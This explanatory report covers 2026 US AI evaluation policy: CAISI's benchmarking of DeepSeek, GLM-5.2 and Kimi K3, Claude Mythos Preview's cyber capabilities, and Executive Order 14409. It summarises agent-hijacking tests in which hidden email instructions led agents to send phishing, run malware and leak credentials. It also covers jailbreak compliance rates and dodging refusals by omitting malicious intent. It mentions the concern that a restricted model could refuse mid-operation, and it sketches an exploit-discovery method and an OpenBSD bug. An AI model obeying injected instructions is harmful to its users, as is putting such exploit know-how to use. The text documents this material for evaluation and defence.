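CAISI called Kimi K2 Thinking only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in cyber and mathematics. That is fair for Cybench, where the two models tied. On CVE-Bench, however, Kimi K2 Thinking scored almost 14 percentage points higher than DeepSeek V3.1 and overtook gpt-oss. The American models also ranked differently on the two benchmarks, with Opus 4 first on CVE-Bench but behind gpt-oss on Cybench.

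For the September report, the center also tested whether the DeepSeek models were safe to use. In *agent hijacking*, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email, to divert it from its user's task. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely as those built on American frontier models to follow such instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login credentials. When testers used a common *jailbreak*, a prompt designed to get around refusals, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

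Lutnick said of the results that "American AI dominates". The Commerce Department both promotes American AI and grades its competitors, so readers have some reason to be wary of how it presents the scores. But CAISI has also published results unfavorable to American companies. In September 2025 it found that an American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. By the following spring, it had found that DeepSeek's next major model was cheaper than its nearest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks.

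### How CAISI combined nine benchmarks into one score

That model was DeepSeek V4 Pro. On May 1, 2026, CAISI (2026) reported that it was the most capable Chinese model the center had tested and was about eight months behind the American frontier. The evaluation used nine benchmarks in five domains. Seven were public and two were unpublished. CAISI built one of the unpublished benchmarks, PortBench, in which a model rewrites a command-line program in a different programming language. The other was the semi-private part of the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, whose tasks a few outside parties may have seen.

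To combine the results, CAISI borrowed from *item response theory*, a method for scoring exams that estimates the ability of the students and the difficulty of the questions at the same time. Each model has an ability θ and each task has a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

When a model's ability θ equals a task's difficulty δ, the model has a 50% chance of solving the task. CAISI estimated these values from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, including older tests that it no longer runs on new models. It then put the abilities on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving any given task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1260, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and V4 Pro scored 800. GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are therefore about 14 times those of V4 Pro, which scored 460 points lower (10^(460/400)). If V4 Pro had an even chance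 of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time.

CAISI gave equal weight to each domain and to each benchmark within a domain. If only the nine benchmarks counted for V4 Pro, the weights would be as follows:

| Benchmark | Domain | Weight | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cyber | 20% | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | 20% | 79% | 63% | 46% |
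| PortBench | Software | 10% | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 10% | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| FrontierScience | Natural sciences | 10% | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Natural sciences | 10% | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 6.7% | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 6.7% | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 6.7% | 99% | 94% | 96% |

The eight-month gap comes mostly from the first three rows, which carry half the weight. V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 to 39 points on those benchmarks and by no more than seven on any of the others. This helps explain why the benchmarks DeepSeek chose made V4 Pro look about as capable as American models released only two months earlier. CAISI said it had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked them for their results.

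It is reasonable to give the first three benchmarks a lot of weight, because two are unpublished, so their tasks are unlikely to have been in V4 Pro's training data, and most of the others are too easy to separate the best models. But the weights are still a choice, and a developer who wanted a model for science questions would find V4 Pro much closer to the frontier than an eight-month gap suggests.

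The formula also assumes that one number can describe a model's ability at everything, so that a stronger model has the same advantage in odds on every task. Hacking results in the GLM-5.2 report don't fit this assumption well. GPT-5.5 beat Mythos Preview on CTF-Archive-Diamond, 70.5% to 65.6%, but lost to it on ExploitBench, the browser-exploit benchmark, 40.7% to 57.2%, so no single ranking fits both results. The formula is also for pass-or-fail tasks, but PortBench gives partial credit, and CAISI doesn't explain in either of its two accounts of the method how it handled that.

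V4 Pro's cyber score is the weakest of the nine. The benchmark contains 285 difficult capture-the-flag challenges from a platform at Arizona State University. CAISI ran V4 Pro on only some of them and used the formula to estimate the 32%. The platform is public, so models may have seen solutions. CAISI limited each attempt to one million "weighted" tokens. Output counts in full, new input counts at 23%, and all input, including text the model rereads at each step, counts at a further 2%. An agent that kept rereading a long record of its work could therefore take in tens of millions of tokens within the limit, so CAISI's budget isn't directly comparable with the 50 million that AISI allowed per puzzle.

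CAISI compared V4 Pro's cost with that of GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model that did about as well on public benchmarks without costing much more per token. On tasks that both models solved, V4 Pro ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive, depending on the benchmark.

### Disagreement over the size of the gap

Brand and Lambert (2026) pointed out in *Latest open artifacts (#21)* that CAISI also found the gap widening over time. Other measurements differ on the trend or the size of the gap. Epoch AI, a research group that combines benchmarks into its own index, estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. AISI found that the gap in hacking ability had shrunk in 2026, which Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, highlighted in *Import AI 465*.

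Part of the disagreement arises because the evaluators measured different things. CAISI compared Chinese models with American ones, Epoch AI compared open models with closed ones, and AISI looked only at hacking. CAISI's and Epoch AI's findings may also be closer than their figures in months suggest. Epoch AI's average gap about equals the difference in score between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and CAISI found V4 Pro about as capable as GPT-5 at a time when GPT-5.5 led its table. The same difference in ability can amount to a longer or shorter lag in months, depending on how quickly the leading models improved during the period.

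CAISI said it chose its benchmarks in advance, which answers the suspicion of cherry-picking but not how to weight them. It promised a fuller account of its method and gave part of it in its July report on GLM-5.2. In that report, CAISI fitted a separate score for hacking, which makes more sense for cyber policy than one that counts mathematics and hacking equally.

### The instruction to stop publishing

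On June 9, 2026, a week after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the order. According to Gizmodo's summary of the Journal's account, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was one of the officials who gave the instruction. Concern was growing at the time that people could misuse advanced models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI was expected to continue testing models and sharing results within the government.

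The account relies on unnamed sources. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the pause, telling the newspaper that carrying out the President's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort". The sources also described a dispute over responsibilities. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. The newspaper called the order a win for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Concern about misuse may have been the real reason for the pause, but the pause also suited officials who were gaining influence over AI testing.

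Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, objected in a June 26 letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the President's science and technology adviser. Budd (2026) argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek's security flaws helps businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He also praised NSA's expertise and asked the administration to let the two agencies work together. He asked only that CAISI be free to publish "to the extent possible". The headline of his office's press release four days later, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), leaves out that qualification.

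CAISI was publishing again within six weeks of the newspaper's report. On July 17, CAISI (2026) released its assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and on July 23 it released a joint assessment with AISI of Moonshot's Kimi K3. Neither release mentions the June instruction. Officials may have lifted it, or they may never have meant it to cover Chinese models. The publication dates don't show which, because the 11 weeks between CAISI's reports on V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 were fewer than the 20 weeks between its reports on Kimi K2 Thinking and V4 Pro, which both came out before anyone reported a pause.

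The July reports include some scores for American models, but only as points of comparison. CAISI rarely published full reports on unreleased American models before June, and it still rarely does. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much the instruction still restricts CAISI, because it would most plausibly cover results that CAISI seldom published anyway.

### What the July reports found

CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released in June 2026. Its overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and its hacking ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. Four months is at the short end of AISI's estimate of the lag for open-weight models. GLM-5.2 solved 39.3% of the capture-the-flag challenges and earned 21.4% of the available points on ExploitBench, both well below GPT-5.5 and Mythos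 Preview.

GLM-5.2's safeguards worked in conversation but not in practical hacking tasks. CAISI gave the model 30 requests with a plainly malicious purpose, and it refused most of them, even when testers used a jailbreak. But it never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, which asked it to build exploits without stating a malicious purpose, so an attacker could avoid refusals by leaving out the purpose.

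GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking better than earlier Chinese models. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks, hidden in emails, calendar events and documents, and none succeeded. CAISI then used an automated system to develop new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood these attacks longer than the other open-weight models tested, but not as long as the closed American models.

Kimi K3 was better at hacking than GLM-5.2 but well behind the leading American models. The testers ran only some of their cyber tests because of the way the model was hosted, and Moonshot had not yet published its weights. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) therefore bases the model's overall cyber score on ExploitBench alone, with a wider margin of error than for other models. The Decoder reports ExploitBench scores of 32.2% for Kimi K3, 24.4% for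 GLM-5.2 and an average of 76.2% for the leading American models. Kimi K3 did not gain the ability to run code of its choice in any of the 41 tasks, while the leading American models did so in an average of 20.

GLM-5.2's score of 24.4% is three percentage points higher than its score in CAISI's report six days earlier. The difference is more than three times the standard error in the earlier report, so a change in setup or scoring is more likely than chance to be the cause. Small gaps between scores from different CAISI reports may not reflect real differences in capability.

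On The Last Ones, UK AISI's simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average. GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the most capable American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. Completing the attack even once matters more when the developer plans to publish the model's weights, since no one can withdraw them afterward. UK AISI planned to run its usual tests after the weights were released.

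### NIST's evaluation platform and other new tests

In July 2026, NIST also launched a broader platform called the AI Technology Evaluation, which grades models on data that NIST provides only for this purpose (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). As with PortBench, using test data that developers have not seen should make the scores harder to inflate. The first phase covers quantum science, genomics and public safety (Bennet, 2026, *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*). That phase doesn't cover hacking, so the platform doesn't replace CAISI's cyber tests or fill gaps in what CAISI publishes about them.

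The center has meanwhile continued to work publicly on testing methods. In October, the AI company Scale released DualChem, its first benchmark through a partnership with the center, to judge the risks of AI models in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). On November 24, the center asked for public comment on draft guidance for uplift tests in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

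## Claude Mythos Preview and the federal response, April and May 2026

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that the company considered too good at hacking to release to the public. It gave the model to a few dozen organizations so that they could fix their software before attackers had anything similar. Within weeks, the Vice President, the Treasury Secretary and the White House chief of staff became involved, while the Pentagon was in litigation with Anthropic.

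### What Anthropic reported

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic used the model to look for software flaws. The company put a program and its source code on a system with no internet access and gave the model a prompt, about a paragraph long, asking it to find a vulnerability. The model first rated the program's files from 1 to 5 by how likely each was to contain an interesting bug. Separate copies then worked on different files, starting with the most promising. Each copy read the code, ran the program to check its guesses, and wrote a report with a demonstration if it found a bug. A final copy filtered out the trivial reports.

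With this method, the model found zero-days in every major operating system and every major web browser. The oldest was a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash a machine over the network if it ran OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. When two computers exchange data, they number the bytes so that the receiver can report which ones arrived. OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps in those reports. It checked which of two numbers came first by subtracting one from the other and seeing whether the result was negative. The numbers are 32 bits long and wrap around to zero, so this works only if they are less than 2³¹ (about two billion) apart. OpenBSD didn't check where a reported range began, so an attacker could send a starting number about 2³¹ away from the real ones. The subtraction overflowed, and OpenBSD treated the number as coming both before the gap and after the last byte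 received. It deleted the only gap on its list, tried to attach a new entry to the deleted one, and crashed.

The search that found this flaw took a thousand runs, cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The successful run cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

Anthropic's previous model, Opus 4.6, had turned flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times when Anthropic repeated the experiment. Carlini and colleagues also ran both models once on each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the worst crash on a five-level scale. Mythos Preview reached the top level, complete control over what the program does next, on ten fully patched programs, while Opus 4.6 never got past the third level.

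Mozilla had already patched the Firefox flaws, and an exploit for the JavaScript engine alone doesn't get an attacker out of the browser's sandbox. Anthropic reported that the model had also combined four flaws into a browser exploit that did escape the sandbox. But the model couldn't build a working exploit for a flaw it found in the software that separates customers on a shared cloud server.

Outsiders couldn't check most of this in April, because more than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched and Anthropic withheld the details. It published cryptographic hashes of some of its reports, short fingerprints that will let anyone confirm later that it wrote those reports in April, but not that the flaws are real. Anthropic also said it had found thousands more high-severity and critical flaws, a figure that rests largely on the model's own ratings. Contractors who reviewed 198 reports gave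 the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases. However, Anthropic sends its most severe findings to human reviewers first, so those 198 reports probably don't represent the rest.

Anthropic had not trained the model specifically to hack. Carlini and colleagues attribute its skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently, which suggests that other developers' models would acquire it too. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model to find a way into a program overnight and had a working exploit by morning. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that the model's ability to build exploits was a main reason for its restricted release. They were most worried that it could combine several partial exploits into a complete attack.

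### How Project Glasswing chose and supplied its partners

Anthropic called the restricted release Project Glasswing. Organizations that get a powerful model before the public, usually to secure their own systems, are called *trusted partners*. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 11 besides Anthropic: the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft; the hardware makers Apple, Nvidia, Broadcom and Cisco; the security companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software, without naming them. Open-source maintainers could apply for access.

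Most of the named partners make software or equipment that other organizations run. Rationing access this way was sensible, since one fix from Microsoft can protect millions of computers, but a hospital or town government that is slow to install the fix benefits less.

The partners were to use the model only for defensive work, such as scanning their code and testing their own networks. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, enough for about 5,000 searches that each cost as much as the OpenBSD search. Once the credits ran out, partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security groups and promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned. In October it moved the project's members into a broader program with three levels of access.

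Lowenkron and Anderson report in *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House* that, on the day of the announcement, a small group in a private online forum gained access to Mythos despite the restrictions. This was a reason to be cautious about expanding the project, because each new partner brings more accounts to protect.

### Outside tests and the skeptics

AISI, the British institute, provided the first independent measurements. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, and it averaged 22 of the range's 32 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. AISI concluded that the model could at least attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once it had a foothold. These results support Anthropic's claims that the model can exploit weaknesses and carry out long attacks. They provide little evidence about its ability to find zero-days in widely used software,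 because AISI had built the weaknesses into the range.

Two months later, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combined about 15 hacking benchmarks, mostly tests of exploitation, into a single index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. At the trend's pace, models would not have reached its score until around November. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. Both models were very likely ahead of the trend, but the distance between them is less certain. Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from four sets of tests, including one that Anthropic created and ran itself.

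Some of the early disagreement arose because people tested different versions of the model. Epoch AI distinguishes an early checkpoint, which was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5, from the stronger version that Glasswing partners received. AISI probably tested the checkpoint first, since the stronger version later finished an industrial range that the model had failed to finish in AISI's first tests. Several of the benchmarks were also nearly saturated, which hid the difference between the stronger version and GPT-5.5.

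The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities recorded for 21 well-known organizations and found 142% more in April, and 262% more in May, than in its baseline for 2025. But the project also sharply increased spending on the search for flaws, and older models might have found many of the same ones with the same budget. Separating the two explanations would require giving an older model and Mythos Preview equal budgets on the same code, which no public study had done by June.

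Skeptics also had some evidence. The security startup AISLE claimed that even some small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. This weakens the idea that only Mythos Preview could understand such flaws, although recognizing a flaw that someone has already found is easier than finding it in an entire program. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had already scanned their code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and reported four that weren't real. Curl's lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that it found problems to a more advanced degree than the earlier tools. One heavily audited program can't settle the matter, but it is a good test of what the model adds after other AI tools have scanned the code.

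Reports from the partners were more favorable. Mozilla rated the model as good as elite human researchers, though the model found no new kinds of flaw. Palo Alto Networks said that frontier models, including OpenAI's, had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks, which is stronger evidence for this generation of models as a whole than for this one. Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage in discovery was probably that it produced fewer false alarms and judged severity better. The curl result does not fit this conclusion well, since four of the five reports were wrong, though the maintainers considered the number of false alarms low.

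Some industry experts suspected a marketing ploy. But David Sacks, a frequent critic of Anthropic who had been the White House's AI and crypto czar, said the cyber risk was "more on the real side", as Boak and O'Brien report in *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO* (2026). The evidence supported Sacks on exploiting flaws, but it did not establish the leap in finding them that Anthropic also claimed.

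### The Pentagon's supply-chain label

The government's interest in the model was awkward because the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a national security supply-chain risk in March. The label bars a company from military contracts, and the Pentagon had never applied it to an American company before. The dispute began over contract terms. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February, President Trump had ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's products.

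Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth applied the supply-chain risk label under two different laws, and the courts have reached opposite results on them. In March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked one designation and Trump's government-wide ban. In August, she struck down that designation as retaliation for Anthropic's criticism of the government, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). On April 8, the day after the Mythos announcement, a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the other designation, as Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026).

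The appeals court upheld that designation 2–1 on September 25, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority accepted Hegseth's argument that a model with too many restrictions might shut down during a military operation. Anthropic then asked the court to reconsider. In November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case.

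In April, Anthropic could not win Pentagon contracts but could still do business with the rest of the government. The Pentagon kept using older versions of Claude that it had already built into sensitive systems.

### Calls, meetings and a warning to banks

About a week before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent questioned the heads of Anthropic, Google's parent company Alphabet, OpenAI, Microsoft and two security companies about the security of AI models and how to respond to cyberattacks, according to a CNBC report cited in *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (Varghese, 2026). TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs* describes an April call, possibly the same one, in which Vance told executives, "We all need to work together on this." Vance had championed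 light regulation of AI but became more worried after a White House briefing on Mythos.

On April 7, Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the chief executives of large banks to the Treasury at short notice. They wanted the banks to know about the risks from Mythos and similar models and to take precautions. Those summoned included the heads of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). None of those five banks was among Anthropic's named partners. JPMorganChase was, but its chief executive couldn't attend.

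*Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (Claims Journal, 2026) attributes most details of the meeting to unnamed sources, but reports that Kevin Hassett, the President's economic adviser, confirmed it on television. Hassett also said that Anthropic had agreed to hold back a public release until officials had "figured everything out". But in its announcement, Anthropic said it first needed better safeguards to block the model's most dangerous outputs, and did not mention government approval.

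By mid-April the White House and Anthropic were negotiating access for federal agencies. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reports that civilian departments wanted the model because it could show where companies and local governments were vulnerable to attack. The Energy Department was worried about the power grid, and Treasury about banks. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over weapons and surveillance hardly affected this work. One official accused Anthropic of "fear tactics" and of using the model to win friends in the government, but agreed that the government had to evaluate every frontier model.

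On April 17, Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Both sides called the meeting productive and expected the next steps to concern departments other than the Pentagon, which let the talks proceed without settling the court case.

Anthropic then proposed adding about 70 organizations, for a total of about 120, and the administration objected. Officials reportedly feared that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve so many users without slowing the government's work. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint" and that it was still discussing new partners with the government, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). If the reported reason is right, the disagreement was partly over who would get a scarce tool. No licensing law required Anthropic to ask permission, but the company needed the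 administration's goodwill and was negotiating its customer list with the White House.

### NSA's use of the model

Axios reported in *Scoop* (2026) on April 19 that NSA was already using Mythos Preview, even though the agency is part of the Defense Department. It cited two sources, one of whom said use was spreading within the department. The sources didn't make clear how NSA was using the model. Other organizations mostly used it to look for weaknesses in their own systems.

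Meanwhile, the department's lawyers were arguing that relying on Anthropic's tools endangered national security. That argument does not strictly contradict NSA's use of the model, because a refusal in combat could put lives at risk, whereas other tools could do the work if the model refused to scan a network. But NSA's use suggests that its officials did not consider the danger of sabotage serious enough to keep the model away from sensitive work.

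More detail came out in June, when Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, cited the head of the NSA as saying that the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. An unnamed official gave a narrower account in SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says*. The official said that in tests with intelligence agencies, the model had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours but had not necessarily exploited them in that time. This account is safer to rely on because it is more cautious and specific, though it still describes flaws in some of the government's most carefully protected systems.

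CISA did not have access to Mythos, although Anthropic had briefed the agency on what the model could do, according to an April 21 Axios article, *Scoop* (2026). The agency had lost more than a third of its staff, but it is unclear whether that was why it lacked access. Operators of power grids and hospitals often rely on CISA for advice on which threats to deal with first, and the agency now had to advise them about Mythos without being able to try it.

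### Why this model changed who handled AI testing

CAISI was reportedly testing Mythos Preview too. Developers and buyers could use the scores from its earlier evaluations to compare models, but Treasury can't use a score on capture-the-flag puzzles to identify which bank is in danger. A zero-day in an operating system that banks use calls for action, but CAISI has no authority over banks or their software.

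Because Anthropic restricted access, someone also had to decide which agencies would get the model, whether they could buy from a company the Pentagon had blacklisted, and whether more private companies should have it first. Much of this negotiation would have been unnecessary if Anthropic had put the model on sale. The political response was therefore driven partly by how the model was released, and not only by what it could do. This may help explain why GPT-5.5, which scored about as well on several benchmarks, did not cause the same alarm.

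Anthropic's Jack Clark said in April that other companies would have similar systems within months and that Chinese open-weight models would have these abilities in a year to a year and a half. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, was already partway to that level in July, when it finished The Last Ones once. By that estimate, defenders had a few months to fix their software, so the warning concerned the people who run networks and supervise banks.

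The work might have gone to CISA, but the administration had spent a year shrinking that agency and shifting influence over policy to the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. Cairncross and Treasury led negotiations over access for civilian agencies. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on April 29 that the White House was drafting an executive action and reviewing possible guidance with companies in "table reads". One option was to let agencies bypass the supply-chain label and use Mythos.

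## The June 2026 executive order and the classified benchmark

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Section 3 directs three agencies to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack, and to design a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the government access to a powerful model before any other outsider. The White House had been discussing drafts with companies since April, and Trump nearly signed an earlier version in May.

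### The postponed signing

In May, spy agencies and the Commerce Department were at odds over who should test models, according to a Washington Post report cited in Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026). The article describes the White House's plans as a sign that the administration wanted the intelligence community to lead. The draft order supports that interpretation. According to PPC Land's *Trump's AI cybersecurity order*, the draft assigned the classified benchmark to Treasury, NSA and CISA, and all three kept that role in the signed order.

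Trump planned to sign the draft on May 21 with technology executives present, but he called the event off hours beforehand. "I didn't like certain aspects of it," he told reporters, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump delays AI executive order after tech industry pushback* (2026). Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and David Sacks had all spoken with him since the previous evening. One source told Axios that Trump delayed the order mainly because he "just hates regulation". But the industry was divided, and OpenAI reportedly supported the order. Trump signed it in private on June 2, though some accounts date it to May 21.

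The lobbying firm BGR compared the draft with the signed order in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (BGR, 2026) and noted two differences. The signed order allows the government up to 30 days with a model, down from 90 in the draft. Some industry officials had wanted 14. The draft also told the three agencies to consult the director of NIST, while the signed order names the Secretary of Commerce, acting through that director. NIST is part of Commerce, so the department was involved in both versions, but the change gave a role to Secretary Howard Lutnick himself.

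BGR's Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, called the shorter window a "minor win" for the industry and said the two texts were practically the same document. Their structure is the same, but the shorter window matters more than he suggests, at least to defenders outside government. AISI, the British testing institute, found that open-weight models match the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. If a review delayed a model's release by the full window, a 90-day review would use up 42% to 74% of the closed models' lead before a bank or utility could try the model on its own systems, while a 30-day review would use up 14% to 25%.

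### Who does what under Section 3

The section gave the agencies 60 days, until August 1, to develop both the benchmark and the voluntary arrangement, which the order calls a framework. The White House text divides the work as follows:

| Role | Officials |
|---|---|
| Develop the benchmark and the framework | Secretary of the Treasury; Secretary of War, through the Director of NSA; Secretary of Homeland Security, through the Director of CISA |
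| Advise on both | White House Chief of Staff, through the National Cyber Director; the President's science and technology adviser; Secretary of Commerce, through the Director of NIST |
| Determine what counts as a "covered frontier model" | Director of NSA |
| Advise the Director of NSA on that determination | National Cyber Director; the science and technology adviser; Director of CISA; others from the Department of War, as appropriate |

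Treasury, Commerce and NIST help develop the benchmark, but the Director of NSA doesn't have to consult them on what counts as covered. Section 3 doesn't mention CAISI, Commerce's testing center, but CAISI can contribute through NIST's advice or if the other agencies ask it to.

Section 3(a) describes the benchmark, which assesses only "advanced cyber capabilities". A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be covered. The agencies are to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a developer may not learn its model's score.

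The order is somewhat unclear about what the Director of NSA decides. It gives him "such a determination" just after a clause about setting the threshold, which could mean that he sets the threshold and someone else applies it. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* interprets the order more broadly, as making him responsible for deciding which models meet the threshold. This reading is more practical because few people outside NSA are likely to have both the test results and the classified threshold.

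Under the framework described in section 3(b), developers could ask the government whether a model under development is covered. If it is, they could give the government access for up to 30 days before they plan to release it "to other trusted partners". This access is subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. The public may have to wait considerably longer than 30 days, because the partners get the model first and the order sets no limit on how long they can have it to themselves.

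Developers could also work with the government to choose the trusted partners. When Anthropic and officials disagreed in the spring over new partners for Claude Mythos Preview, they had no agreed procedure for settling the dispute. Section 3 makes the choice joint but has no rule for resolving disagreements.

Under Section 3(c), nothing in Section 3 authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This keeps officials from using Section 3 as the legal basis for a license but doesn't limit their powers under other laws, so the clause is narrower than the explicit prohibition Defense One describes. Ten days after the signing, Commerce used export controls to restrict two Anthropic models, which is one reason some critics call the system licensing in practice.

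The order doesn't require companies to take part, and it sets no penalty for refusing. It also sets no passing score and doesn't require developers to fix what the testers find. Under a general provision at the end, the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a company can't rely on the order itself to challenge its model's designation.

### One model's path through the process

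Suppose a developer wants to start selling a closed model to the public on December 1. It also wants to give 40 banks, utilities and software makers access from November 1 so that they can fix their own systems first.

In September, the developer finds that the model finishes a simulated 32-step network attack in six of ten runs. The threshold is classified, so the developer can't compare this result with it and asks the government whether the model is covered. NSA can't answer without testing the model, so the developer has to provide some access first. The order doesn't make clear whether this testing counts toward the 30 days.

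The Director of NSA decides that the model is covered. The developer may learn the model's score or only the decision. If the developer agrees to go further, the government can have the model from October 2. Under the May draft, the same November date could have meant handing the model over as early as August 3, when it might not have been ready.

During October, agencies can run more tests. They might also use the model to look for flaws in their own networks, as intelligence agencies had done with Mythos Preview. Meanwhile, the developer and officials discuss its list of 40 partners. If officials want to drop five and add ten, the developer can refuse under Section 3 and still release the model on schedule. But it may be reluctant to refuse, since the government is also a large customer and has other legal powers over it.

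The model that NSA tests in September may not be the one that partners receive in November, as probably happened with AISI's first tests of Mythos Preview. Further training after the test could move a model from just below the threshold to above it. Testing a nearly finished version avoids most of this problem but leaves the developer less time to act on the results.

The developer could also skip the process, but Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, warned that its model could still be designated. "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label," he wrote, in a post quoted by Breaking Defense (2026). His warning has less force before release, when NSA would have trouble testing a model that the developer hadn't shared. Once the model is on sale, NSA can test it as any customer could, though probably with its safeguards on, and could then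 designate it a covered model without the developer's agreement.

### The companion memorandum, NSPM-11

Trump also issued a memorandum in June on the use of AI by the military and intelligence agencies, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Section 3 of the order is about whether a model is dangerous in an attacker's hands, while the memorandum is mostly about whether the government can depend on a model it uses itself. It calls for testing that shows models to be reliable and controllable, and directs agencies to make sure that no company can disable or materially alter a model that a mission depends on without the government's knowledge and approval.

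Three of its instructions directly concern testing. Within 90 days, White House officials were to plan an AI test range for national security uses, if Congress provided the money. Within 120 days, the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence were to submit standard methods for testing and verifying AI, at the appropriate classification level. The AI Security Center's partnerships with companies, which may include joint red-team exercises, had the same 120-day deadline.

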